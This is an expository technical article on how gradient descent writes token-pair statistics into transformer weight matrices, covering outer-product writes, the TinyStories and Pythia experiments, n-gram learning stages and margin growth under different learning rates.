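Varying ℓ weakens the shortcut, because each value of ℓ adds a different position link while all of them reinforce the same trigger link. If ℓ is equally likely to be any integer from 3 to 8 and there is one trigger, the strongest position link is about a quarter as strong as the trigger link. More triggers make the problem harder, because each gets a smaller share of the useful weight. Kawata and colleagues prove that the largest tolerable ratio of position-link strength to trigger-link strength is inversely proportional to the number of triggers.

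### Early bigrams and later competition

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together, the feed-forward matrix learned the global bigrams early. Recall in the attention output matrix also rose quickly, but accuracy after repeated triggers improved more slowly, probably because the key-query matrices took longer to learn.

The feed-forward matrix has an advantage because it receives the current character at full strength, whereas attention dilutes it among the others. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, calculate the difference for a task in which one fixed, generic token follows the trigger with probability α. After one step from zero, the feed-forward matrix gives the generic token a margin of about ηα. At the same learning rate, the attention value matrix gives it a margin of about ηα/N and needs on the order of N sequences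 for a reliable estimate.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti found the same division of labor in a two-layer model they trained with α = 0.5. The model learned the generic token first. When they removed the second feed-forward layer after training, the remaining model assigned a probability of about 0.98 to the correct character from the context.

Frequency still affected the stored weights at the end of training. In Bietti and colleagues' model, the second key-query matrix had weaker links for capital letters, which are rarer triggers, than for lowercase letters. The attention output matrix had nearly uniform weights, as expected given that all output characters were equally common.

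Later in joint training, recall in the attention output matrix fell slightly, and the feed-forward matrix moved away from the true bigram probabilities. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two matrices. The feed-forward matrix also receives the second attention layer's output, so it can learn to use that signal instead of storing only bigrams. The target pairs were the researchers' guess at a solution, so lower recall may mean the model learned a different one. Recall curves were similar in a larger model in which all parameters, including the embeddings, were trained.

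### What a matrix cannot store about sets

Since W is linear, it acts on each part of a sum separately:

W (e_i + e_j) = W e_i + W e_j

The score of an output for a set of tokens is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. This prevents W from giving an arbitrary set its own output. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and lives in Rome, while Bo was born in Rome and lives in Paris. The input is the sum of a person's embedding and an embedding for "born in" or "lives in". For each of the four embeddings, take the score of Paris minus the score of Rome. Correct answers require

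Ann + born > 0 and Bo + lives > 0

Ann + lives < 0 and Bo + born < 0

where each name stands for its score difference. Adding the top two gives a positive total, and adding the bottom two gives a negative one, but both totals contain the same four numbers. No matrix can satisfy all four conditions, even with orthogonal embeddings and unlimited dimensions.

Applying Lemma 2 to training gives the same answer. If the four facts are equally common, the mean input before Paris equals the mean input before Rome, so the first write is exactly zero. Because the loss is convex in W, W = 0 is already a minimum, and further steps won't lower the loss.

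The limit applies when different relations share answers. In the task of *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, however, each relation has its own set of answers, such as capitals or languages. A matrix can then let "France" raise the scores of Paris and French, and "capital" raise those of Paris and Tokyo. Paris scores highest because both tokens raise its score.

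A nonlinear layer can separate the colliding sets. Bietti and colleagues describe a layer with one hidden unit per set, where each unit responds only if the input matches its set closely enough. With orthogonal tokens and inputs scaled to unit length, a two-token set has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.5 with a set that shares one token, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a similar layer that recalls every fact using three hidden units for each possible combination of subject and answer.

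Far fewer units are enough if the embeddings can change. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction in which each subject's embedding contains its answers for all relations, and a small nonlinear network selects the answer for the queried relation. For a fixed number of relations, the network's width grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

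## Full transformers trained on natural text

Bietti and colleagues froze most of their transformer and trained it on synthetic text, so they knew in advance what each matrix should store. Im and colleagues instead trained every matrix of an attention-only transformer at once on ordinary stories, and derived a formula for each matrix based on word counts in the text. Their proof covers only a few training steps, but in experiments the formulas described the weights well for thousands of steps.

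### An attention-only transformer with one-hot tokens

The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers or normalization. Each token enters as a one-hot row vector with M entries, where M is the vocabulary size, and the residual stream keeps this width in every layer. Every weight matrix therefore has M rows and M columns, and each entry links one token to another. The main experiment uses a 3,000-word vocabulary, so each matrix has 9 million entries. A three-layer model has seven such matrices.

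If X contains the one-hot vectors of a text, with one row per position, the model computes

h_0 = X

h_l = h_{l−1} + A_l h_{l−1} V_l for each layer l

scores = h_L W_out

V_l is the value matrix of layer l, W_out is the output matrix, and A_l contains the attention weights. The weight that position t gives to position m, which is t itself or an earlier one, comes from a softmax over the scores

h_t W_K h_m^T + P_{t−m}

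where W_K is the layer's key-query matrix and P_{t−m} is a trainable number for the distance between the two positions. Because tokens are row vectors here, W_out has a row for each input and a column for each output, which makes it the transpose of W as defined above.

Im and colleagues train all the matrices together, but their embeddings are one-hot vectors, which don't overlap and stay as fixed during training as the embeddings in the frozen models.

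### Three statistics of a text

The bigram matrix B contains the centered pair frequencies from the first gradient step:

B(x,y) = p(x,y) − p(x)/M

In an example with ten pairs of adjacent words, "red car" appears three times, "red truck" three times and "to go" four times, so the vocabulary has five words. "Red" makes up 0.6 of the inputs, and dividing that by the five words gives 0.12. After "red", "car" and "truck" therefore each get 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18, and the other three words get −0.12. After "to", "go" gets 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32, and the other four words get −0.08.

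The interchangeability matrix B^T B compares two tokens by what comes directly before them. Its entry for y and y′ is the sum over x of B(x,y) B(x,y′). The entry for "car" and "truck" is 0.18² + 0.08² = 0.039, which is positive because both follow "red", even though they never occur together. The entry for "car" and "go" is −0.047. Without the centering, the entry for y and y′ would be p(y) p(y′) times the probability that a random occurrence of y and a random occurrence of y′ follow the same word. Frequent words therefore get large entries even when they are only modestly similar.

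The context matrix Φ covers longer distances. At each position where y comes next, x makes up some share of the tokens so far. The uncentered entry Φ(y,x) is the sum of these shares divided by the total number of positions. Centering then subtracts the average entry for x over all outputs.

In the text "the pond has fish", the model makes three predictions. The words "the", "pond" and "has" each make up a third of the text before "fish". Dividing by the three predictions gives each an uncentered entry of 1/9, or 0.11, for "fish". But "the" also comes before "pond" and "has", which raises its average over the four possible outputs to 0.15. Subtracting that average gives "the" a centered entry of −0.04 for "fish", while "pond", with an average of only 0.07, has a higher centered entry of +0.04.

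Φ is also an instance of Lemma 2 from Bietti and colleagues. Apart from the learning rate, it is the write to a matrix that starts at zero and takes the average of all the tokens so far as input.

Im and colleagues listed the 30 words with the largest entries for several example words in TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The bigram list for "red" includes "ball", "car", "dress" and "balloon". The interchangeability list for "happy" includes "sad", "excited" and "scared", which are opposite or close in meaning but fit the same slots in a sentence. The context list for "fish" includes "pond", "lake" and "boat". The published lists are selections from the top 30, so they show that some of the strongest links are meaningful, but others may not be.

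### Why the matrices start to learn one after another

If every weight starts at zero, all outputs have probability 1/M, attention spreads evenly over the positions so far, and the value matrices add nothing to the residual stream. W_out therefore receives only the current token as input, so its first write is ηB, as for a single matrix.

No other matrix changes on this step. A value matrix can affect the loss only through W_out, so it has no effect while W_out is zero. A key-query matrix can only move attention between positions, which makes no difference while the value matrix maps every position to zero.

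On the second step W_out equals ηB, so an error signal of order η reaches the value matrices. Multiplying by the learning rate gives the write

η² Φ^T B^T

On the third step, W_out is about 2ηB and each value matrix is about η² Φ^T B^T. The gradient of a key-query matrix contains their product, which is of order η³. Multiplying the gradient by the learning rate η gives a write of 2η⁴Q, where Q is a fourth matrix of text statistics built from the other three.

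For example, in the value matrix's formula, Φ^T maps "pond" to words that tend to come later, such as "fish", and B^T maps "fish" to words that tend to come directly before it, such as "big". So for the input "pond", the value matrix adds something like "big" to the residual stream, and W_out then raises the score of "fish" because "fish" often follows "big". The value matrix can raise the score of "fish" only by adding words that "fish" follows, because W_out contains little besides bigrams at this point. The product of the two matrices is Φ^T B^T B, so "pond" raises the scores of "fish" and of words interchangeable with it.

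Q links the current token to earlier tokens that help predict the next one. For each pair of current and earlier tokens, it averages g_t, the benefit of extra attention from the two-layer model, over the whole text. The position numbers P receive the same quantities, averaged by distance instead of by token pair.

Every layer gets nearly the same writes, because the input to each layer is still almost exactly X and the residual connections carry the error signal back to every layer nearly unchanged.

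The later coefficients come from summing over the steps. After j steps W_out is about jηB, so the next write to a value matrix is j times η² Φ^T B^T. Over s steps these writes add up to s(s−1)/2 times η² Φ^T B^T. The next write to a key-query matrix after j steps has the coefficient j × j(j−1)/2. The first five of these coefficients are 0, 0, 2, 9 and 24, which total 35. For large s the total is about s⁴/8.

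This order resembles the one in Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiments, although Im and colleagues freeze nothing.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 4.1 of Im and colleagues, the source of the earlier error bound for the output matrix, also bounds the errors of the other matrices. It measures every error by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For three layers, texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the values after five steps are:

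| Matrix | Formula after s steps | Coefficient at s = 5 | Bound on the error | Error bound at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | sη B | 0.025 | 3(sη)² | 0.0019 |
| Value | s(s−1)/2 η² Φ^T B^T | 0.00025 | 12(sη)³ | 0.00019 |
| Key-query | about (sη)⁴/8 for large s, times Q | 0.00000002 | 13(sη)⁵ T | 0.000025 |

T is the length of the text. Five steps is also as far as the theorem goes in this setting, because it requires that

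s ≤ (1/η) × min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

where L is the number of layers. The two terms in the bracket are 0.044 and 0.028, and dividing the smaller by 0.005 gives 5.6. At a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 0.56, so the theorem does not cover even the first step. The number of layers also cannot exceed √T/4, which rules out a fourth layer unless the text has at least 256 tokens.

A bound is useful only if it is smaller than the formula's length. For the output matrix at five steps, B's length must therefore be above 0.075. It would be about 0.1 for a text with 100 equally common pairs, which is enough, but only about 0.03 for a text with 1,000.

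The other two bounds, for the value and key-query matrices, are too loose for natural text at this learning rate. The square of B's norm is at most the frequency of the most common pair of words, and the norm of Φ^T B^T is at most twice that of B. So for the value bound to be smaller than the formula, a single pair would have to make up at least 14% of the text. For the key-query matrices, the proof's limits on B and Φ make the error bound more than 200 times the norm of the formula.

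These bounds shrink faster than the formulas as the learning rate falls, so the theorem establishes the form of the weights in the limit of very small steps. It gives little information about how accurate that form is in an actual training run.

The assumption about the starting weights is just as strict. They can be random, but with a vocabulary of 3,000 and the values above, the standard deviation of each weight can be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) follows the reference code in using a standard deviation of 0.02 to imitate the initial output embeddings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. With starting weights of that size, W_out would pass an error signal to the value matrices on the first step, and the strict sequence of η, η² and η⁴ would not hold.

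### Training on TinyStories

To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on 65,536 stories that use only the 3,000 most common words. They cut each story to 201 tokens and used batches of 2,048 stories, so one pass through the data (an epoch) took 32 steps. A second model used byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

They compared each trained matrix with its formula by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both lengths. It is 1 if the matrices are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two random matrices with 9 million entries each, a typical value is 0.0003. At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest values at any point in training were:

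| Matrix | 3,000 words, 100 epochs | 10,000 byte-pair tokens, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Key-query | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |

A hundred epochs are 3,200 steps, more than 600 times the number the theorem covers. Some of the small remaining difference may be sampling error, because Im and colleagues computed the formulas from only the first batch.

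The small scores help explain why the agreement lasts so long. After 3,200 steps at this rate, sη is 16, so the formula for W_out gives a score of about 0.16 to a pair that makes up 1% of the text. A score would need to be around log 3,000, or about 8, to dominate 3,000 outputs. The direct path from the current token has therefore barely moved the predictions away from uniform, and the writes stay nearly the same from step to step.

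A run with a learning rate of 0.05 is a harder test. All matrices still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The article doesn't name the learning rate for these figures, but they belong to the 0.05 run: the plot of the similarities is labeled "Large LR", and a separate experiment on the models trained at 0.05 starts from a loss of 5.349. A loss of 5.35 corresponds to a uniform choice among about 210 words instead of 3,000, so the model had learned a good deal by then. The formulas still accounted for about half of each matrix's squared length or more (0.7² is 0.49).

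In that separate experiment, Im and colleagues tested how much the formulas matter for predictions by removing from one matrix at a time the part proportional to its formula. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than a uniform guess. For the value matrices, the loss rose to between 6.19 and 6.53. For the key-query matrices, it rose to at most 5.361, an increase of about 0.01.

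A key-query matrix can match its formula almost perfectly while contributing very little to the predictions, so the high similarities in the table don't show how much each matrix affects them. At this stage, the model probably works much as it would with uniform attention, combining bigrams with an average over the words so far.

Cosine similarity, like the recall probe, does not depend on scale, so these tests check the form of each matrix but not the coefficients sη, s(s−1)/2 η², and so on. Only the removal experiment gives evidence about the coefficients' relative sizes, and its results agree with the predicted order.

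The frequency weighting also weakens the test, because cosine similarity multiplies entries together and a few large ones can determine the result. Suppose a matrix's entries, sorted by size, fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A second matrix that kept only the ten largest entries and had zeros elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first. Keeping the 200 largest would raise this to 0.9985, the figure for the output matrix in the table. The test is therefore strong evidence that the most common pairs have the predicted weights, but not that the millions of rare pairs do. Checking those would require a separate comparison for each frequency band.

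### Comparison with Pythia

Im and colleagues also looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of language models that EleutherAI released with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), this model has 24 layers, 2,048 dimensions and 154 checkpoints. The checkpoints include step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step after that.

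Pythia has feed-forward layers, 16 attention heads per layer and ordinary embeddings, so one cannot read links between tokens directly from its weights. Im and colleagues gave the model each token in the vocabulary as a one-token text and recorded the vector after every layer. They computed the covariance matrix of these vectors, which measures how similarly the model represents any two tokens. They also computed the covariance matrix of the rows of Φ^T B^T, using 100,000 samples of OpenWebText and scaling each row to length 1. Both matrices have one row and one column per token, so their cosine similarity is well defined even though the underlying vectors have different widths. For attention, they averaged the key-query products of all heads in a layer, converted the average to a token-by-token table and compared its covariance matrix with that of Q.

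The reported agreement is very strong early in training, in all 24 layers for the token vectors and in all but the first for attention. It gradually fades over the checkpoints up to step 512, starting with the earlier layers. Using FineWeb, another collection of web text, in place of OpenWebText gave very similar results. Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output made little difference except in the first layer, where that output seems to give the token vectors the predicted structure.

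Individual heads differed more. Heads in layer 2 took longer to resemble Q than heads in later layers. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24, which suggests that heads specialize first in the middle of the network.

In Pythia-160M, a smaller model of the same family, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured a loss of 11.04 at step 2, 9.99 at step 32, 7.43 at step 256 and 5.43 at step 1,000, when it was still falling. The comparison up to step 512 therefore covers the period in which the model moves from uniform guessing to rough predictions.

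Matching covariance matrices is much weaker evidence than matching weights. Rotating all the token vectors the same way leaves their covariance matrix unchanged, so the test can show that the model treats the predicted tokens as similar, but not that any matrix maps "pond" to the predicted output. In one-token texts, attention can also only read from one position, so the token vectors contain no information about how the model combines words.

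A shared dependence on token frequency could also produce high values. Liu and colleagues found that the two main directions of variation in the output embeddings sort tokens by frequency in every model they examined, including Pythia. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* summarizes earlier findings that the effective rank of a model's representations, roughly the number of directions they use, drops sharply at the beginning of pretraining. A direction that dominates both covariance matrices largely determines their similarity. For example, if both have the same main direction, three times as strong as everything else combined, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is still 0.9. Comparing Pythia with a matrix built from token frequencies alone would show how much of the agreement can be explained without bigrams and contexts.

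### Unigram and bigram stages in predictions

Other researchers have studied models' predictions rather than their weights. If early weights store frequencies, early predictions should resemble first unigram probabilities (the overall frequencies of tokens) and then bigram probabilities.

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tested this at about 200 points in the training of two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At each point they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the unigram distribution. In all four models, the predictions approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while continuing toward the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too.

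The predictions' initial movement toward the bigram distribution is weak evidence of bigram learning, because any model that predicts unigram frequencies is already closer to the bigram distribution than a uniform guess is. Chang and Bergen concluded that this overlap explains most of the early improvement. The better evidence is that the predictions kept moving toward the bigram distribution after they had begun to move away from the unigram distribution.

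The unigram stage made predictions worse for some rare words. In one of the LSTMs, for example, the probability of "lollipop" initially fell below a uniform guess. The first gradient step has the same effect on any output whose overall frequency is below 1/M, because the part of its pair weights that depends only on frequency is negative.

But the first write stores bigram information as well as overall frequencies, so why should the unigram stage come first? The general write for mixed inputs gives a likely reason. Suppose the input for token x is c + e_x, where the vector c is the same for every token and the vectors e_x have unit length and are orthogonal to c and to one another. After one step from zero, the score of y following x is

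η [ |c|² (p(y) − 1/M) + p(x) (p(y|x) − 1/M) ]

Every example contributes to the first (unigram) term, but only examples with input x contribute to the second (bigram) term. If c has length 1 and x makes up 1% of the text, their coefficients are 1 and 0.01. One-hot inputs have no shared vector c, but biases, overlapping embeddings and attention averages can all supply one in ordinary transformers.

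Liu and colleagues found that trained models store this unigram information in their output embeddings. They searched for a single vector whose dot products with those embeddings, after a softmax, reproduce the token frequencies of the training text. At the start of training, the best such vector did little better than a uniform guess. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the remaining error fell to about a tenth within a few hundred steps and was close to zero after a few thousand. A model can then predict unigram frequencies just by adding this vector to its final state.

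Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the evidence to 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They correlated the log probabilities each model gave to words in natural sentences with those from n-gram counts, where an n-gram is a sequence of n words. During training, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had likewise described five training runs as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement.

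At the unigram peak, word frequency, five-word counts and the similarity between a word and its context together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities. Frequency accounted for most of this. The share explained by all three later dropped but remained at least half, even in the largest models. Larger models moved further from unigram predictions than smaller ones.

Until about step 32 in most models, and step 128 in the smallest, the same three measures explained less than half of the variance. This fits the earlier point that noise from random initialization can outweigh the first writes.

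*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) used a test that does not rely on correlations. It measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on artificial text sampled from unigram and bigram models of their training data. This text contains no other regularities, so a model's loss on it shows how closely the model follows those statistics. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, notes that the loss curves are U-shaped, meaning the models get better at predicting this text and later get worse. After about step 8,000, the largest Pythia model also began to learn the bigram statistics in context from the artificial text, so a low loss at that stage does not necessarily come from pairs stored in the weights.

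None of these studies tests the outer-product form. Michaelov and colleagues found the same stages in transformers, in RWKV, a modern recurrent network, and in Mamba, a type of network without attention. From step 80 onward, the predictions of the three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. They suggest that the next-word task may matter more than the architecture. The formula for the first write is compatible with this, since it depends on the loss and the data and applies to any network that ends in a matrix followed by a softmax. But other mechanisms could produce the same stages.

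The stages also don't show whether models prefer simple patterns or merely frequent ones. *Position* notes that simple patterns may just be the ones that occur most often in the data. The first write supports this explanation, because nothing in its formula favors simplicity and unigram frequencies are learned early only because every example contributes to them. Chang and Bergen's word-learning data also support it. A word's frequency alone accounted for more than 90% of the variation in when a model learned it, compared with about 1% in children.

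The timing of the stages allows another, rougher comparison with the theory. Pythia processed about 2 million tokens per step, while the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied on OpenWebText processed about 0.5 million. If the timing depended on the number of tokens processed, the OpenWebText models should have needed about four times as many steps to reach each stage, but they generally needed fewer. Under gradient descent, the pair weights grow with sη and a larger batch only makes them less noisy, so more tokens per step should not speed up the stages. Differences in learning rate between the models could also explain the result.

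## How the pair weights change as predictions improve

Im and colleagues' formulas fit best while predictions are nearly uniform, and the fit weakened as the loss fell in their run with the larger learning rate. The gradient formula holds for every W, so the outer products stay the same throughout training and only their coefficients change. In simple cases we can calculate how they change.

### Frequency times residual

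At any point in training, one step of gradient descent changes the pair weight of x and y by

η p(x) (p(y|x) − p̂(y|x))

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the gradient into the input frequency p(x), the residual and the outer product. Training cannot change p(x) or the outer product, so every change in the size of the writes comes from the residual.

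The residual shrinks toward zero as the prediction approaches the true probability. If a step makes the predicted probability too high, the residual becomes negative and the next step subtracts some of the stored weight.

Frequent inputs receive the largest writes at first, so their predictions improve soonest and their writes also shrink soonest.

### An exact solution for two outputs

*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* exactly solves a small case with two outputs and one correct output per input, where all embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1. The inputs then don't affect one another, and each has its own margin m.

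At margin m, the model gives the correct output a probability of e^m / (1 + e^m), which leaves a residual of 1 / (1 + e^m). One step adds ηp(x) times this residual to the correct score and subtracts the same amount from the wrong one. The margin therefore rises by

2η p(x) / (1 + e^m)

For small steps, let t be the number of steps times η, and let c = 2p(x). The margin then obeys

(1 + e^m) dm/dt = c

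Integrating both sides from W = 0, where m = 0, gives

m + e^m = 1 + ct

Cabannes and colleagues keep the 1 in their appendix but drop it in the main text. It matters only when t is small.

While m is small, e^m is about 1 + m, so the margin is about p(x)t. It is proportional to frequency, as it is after the first step. Once m is large, e^m dwarfs m and the margin is about log(ct). For two inputs with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, the equation gives:

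| t | Margin of the frequent input | Margin of the rare input | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 5.17 | 2.90 | 1.8 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 9.80 | 7.60 | 1.3 | 2.20 |

Frequency and time enter the equation only as a product, so the rare input reaches the same margins as the frequent one but takes nine times as long. Early on, margins grow in proportion to time, so the rare input's margin is a ninth of the frequent input's. Once growth becomes logarithmic in time, the rare input's margin is smaller by a fixed log 9, or 2.20.

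The ratio tends to 1, so in the limit all pairs have equal weight and W points in the direction of the maximum-margin solution. But this convergence is impractically slow. The ratio would not fall to 1.1 until t reached about 17 billion.

The writes even out much sooner than the weights. Per unit of learning rate, the write for each input has size p(x) / (1 + e^m), which starts at 0.45 for the frequent input and 0.05 for the rare one. At t = 10 the sizes are 0.052 and 0.031. They become equal at about t = 56, and after that the rare input receives slightly larger writes. Once an input has a large margin, e^m is about 2p(x)t, so its write is about 1/(2t) regardless of its frequency. An input the model has barely begun to learn still receives a write of about p(x)/2. The writes at time t are therefore roughly proportional to the input frequencies, with each frequency capped at 1/t.

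The inputs' shares of the average loss even out in the same way. The frequent input accounts for 85% of the average loss at t = 1 and about half at t = 100. Li and colleagues prove a similar law for K items with K different outputs. Up to constant factors, the loss on an item with frequency p falls as 1/(pt). The average weights each item's loss by p, so every item contributes about 1/t and the total is about K/t.

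### Large vocabularies and overlapping inputs

With M orthogonal outputs, the same argument gives

(M − 1)m + e^m = 1 + M p(x) t

The margin is now close to p(x)t until e^m is comparable to M, so a large vocabulary prolongs the early period. With M = 50,257, two inputs that make up 1% and 0.1% of the text have margins of 9.7 and 1.0 at t = 1,000, still almost in proportion to frequency. Their margins are 15.3 and 9.7 at t = 10,000, and 17.7 and 15.3 at t = 100,000. The ratio falls from 9.7 to 1.2 as t grows a hundredfold because every learned margin includes the same large term, log M, and frequency affects only the added term, log(p(x)t).

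Overlap between inputs slows learning but doesn't change the final difference between their margins. For two inputs with overlap r and two outputs, Cabannes and colleagues prove that this difference tends to log(p₁/p₂). Each input's write also changes the other's margin, lowering it if r is positive. The difference settles once the two writes are equal in size. In the earlier example with frequencies 0.75 and 0.25 and an overlap of 0.8, the frequent input's margin ends up ahead by about log 3, or 1.1. When the writes are equal, each cancels four fifths of the other input's margin growth, so both margins grow at a fifth of the rate they would without overlap.

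### The endpoint for inputs with several outputs

Most tokens in ordinary text have more than one possible successor. Gradient descent then has a finite target for the outputs that do occur. Bietti and colleagues note that with near-orthogonal embeddings, the predicted probabilities at the minimum of the loss approximately equal the true ones. Taking the logarithm of the softmax turns this into a condition on the scores:

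score of y given x = log p(y|x) + a constant for each x

The constant can take any value because adding the same number to every output's score leaves the softmax unchanged. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) states the condition without a constant, as the difference between two outputs' scores being equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When W starts at zero and the embeddings are orthonormal, each input's pair weights sum to zero, so the constant is minus the average of log p(y|x) over the outputs.

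The input's frequency does not appear in this endpoint at all. Suppose A makes up 90% of the inputs and B 10%. X, Y and Z follow A with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and follow B with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With η = 1 for the first step, the pair weights are:

| Pair | Conditional probability | Weight after one step | Weight at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→X | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
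| A→Y | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| A→Z | 0.1 | −0.21 | −0.96 |
| B→X | 0.8 | 0.047 | 1.39 |
| B→Y | 0.1 | −0.023 | −0.69 |
| B→Z | 0.1 | −0.023 | −0.69 |

After one step, A→X has five times the weight of B→X because A is much more common. At the endpoint, B→X has the larger weight because X follows B more reliably.

The weight of A→Y changes sign because its probability of 0.3 is below the ordinary average of the three probabilities (0.333), which sets the sign at the first step, but above their geometric mean, which sets it at the endpoint. The small probability of Z lowers the geometric mean to 0.262.

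Like the first write, the endpoint splits into a part for association and a part for overall output frequency:

log p(y|x) = log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] + log p(y)

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of x and y, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The second term keeps the scores of common tokens high after most inputs.

Near the endpoint, each input's remaining error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to p(x), so rare inputs reach it last. Li and colleagues study this in a model with K items in which the label is correct with probability 1 − α and otherwise a random draw from all K outputs. For K = 100 and α = 0.1, the final margin is log 901, or 6.8, for common and rare items alike. An item's loss approaches its minimum no faster than about e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate and t here counts steps. Raising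 η to speed up rare items works only up to a limit of order 1/p₁, above which the most frequent item's weights are unstable at the minimum.

The sum of these exponentials over many items decays slowly, as a power law. Li and colleagues divide the items into groups whose total frequencies follow a power law with exponent β above 1, and let the number of groups grow with the number of steps T. The average loss then approaches its minimum no faster than T^(−(1−1/β)), up to logarithmic factors. At β = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the gap between the loss and its minimum takes at least about eight times as many steps.

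If an output never follows an input, its score has no finite endpoint, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In Thrampoulidis's example, "She is excellent at her role as a" can precede "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", but not "run". The score of "run" falls without limit, while the differences among the other three scores settle at the log ratios of their probabilities. Most outputs in a real vocabulary never follow a given context, so the weights can keep growing long after the probabilities of the outputs that do follow it are right.

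Thrampoulidis's result requires that a single W satisfy the log-ratio conditions for all contexts at once. Linearly independent input embeddings guarantee this, but when there are more contexts than embedding dimensions, such a W may not exist. The gradient can then vanish while individual residuals do not, because overlaps between inputs let their writes cancel.

### How the learning rate reshapes the weights

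In the calculations with small steps, the learning rate only set the speed. With large steps it also changes which weights the matrix ends up with. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes and colleagues work this out for training on one example at a time, where each input has one correct output. Let q be the pair weight and γ the learning rate. If the wrong scores stay near zero, each sighting of the pair changes its weight by

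q → q + γ / (1 + e^q / M)

A pair's frequency affects only how many times the pair is seen, and does not appear in the update itself. The pair gains almost γ each time it is seen until q approaches log M, and little after that.

Cabannes and colleagues applied the update to 100 inputs whose counts fall off as (x + 3)^(−2), with a single sighting of the rarest. The most common input then occurs about 663 times. They compared the resulting weights with powers of the frequency, p^ρ. The table gives their values of ρ next to the weights that the update produces with five outputs, the number in their other experiments:

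| Learning rate γ | Weight after 1 sighting | Weight after 663 sightings | Ratio | Matching ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 630 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 5.7 | 69 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

At γ = 0.001, even the most common pair stays well below saturation, and the weights are nearly proportional to the counts. At γ = 10, a single occurrence takes a pair past saturation, and the other 662 occurrences of the most common pair add only 2.2 to its weight.

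The middle value of ρ is a rough summary. If the weights followed a true power of 0.35, the most common pairs would have about 10 times the weight of the least common, not 69 times. The weights level off among common inputs, which have saturated, but stay nearly proportional to frequency among rare ones.

A larger γ increases the total amount of training, which would even out the weights under small steps too, and it also makes each step overshoot. Without the overshoot, the weights would be much less even. If each step at γ = 10 were split into many tiny steps with the same total learning rate, the rarest pair's weight would reach only 3.5 and the most common pair's 10.4, a ratio of 3.0 instead of 1.3. A single large step raises the rare pair's weight further because the whole step uses the residual from before the update, when the pair was still unknown.

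The same reasoning explains why large batches favor frequency weights. In a batch of b examples, input x occurs about b p(x) times, and all its occurrences use the same residual. Its contribution to the update therefore grows in proportion to the number of occurrences, whereas in single-example training the residual is already smaller the second time x occurs.

Cabannes and colleagues checked the approximation against real training with 100 inputs, five outputs and a Zipf exponent of 2. With 100 dimensions, it accurately predicted the error over 1,000 epochs at learning rates of 1 and 10. With ten dimensions, it failed because interference changes the scores of wrong outputs, which the update assumes are near zero.

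In a simulation where the matrix was too small for all the pairs (ten inputs, five dimensions), a step with learning rate γ = 10 stored a missing pair at once but risked erasing earlier ones. At γ = 0.1, earlier pairs survived, but a rare pair did not occur often enough to build up. Cabannes and colleagues suggest starting with a large learning rate while the matrix has room and reducing it later, so that only frequent pairs can displace stored ones.

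### More pairs than dimensions

With far more pairs than dimensions, the margins no longer follow separate equations. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* replaces the exact gradient with a simpler one. Pairs that the matrix has recovered get a residual of 0 and drop out, and all others get a residual of 1:

gradient step ≈ η Σ_{i>k} p_i u_i e_i^T

where k is the number of pairs recovered so far. Each step thus resembles a first step on the data that remains.

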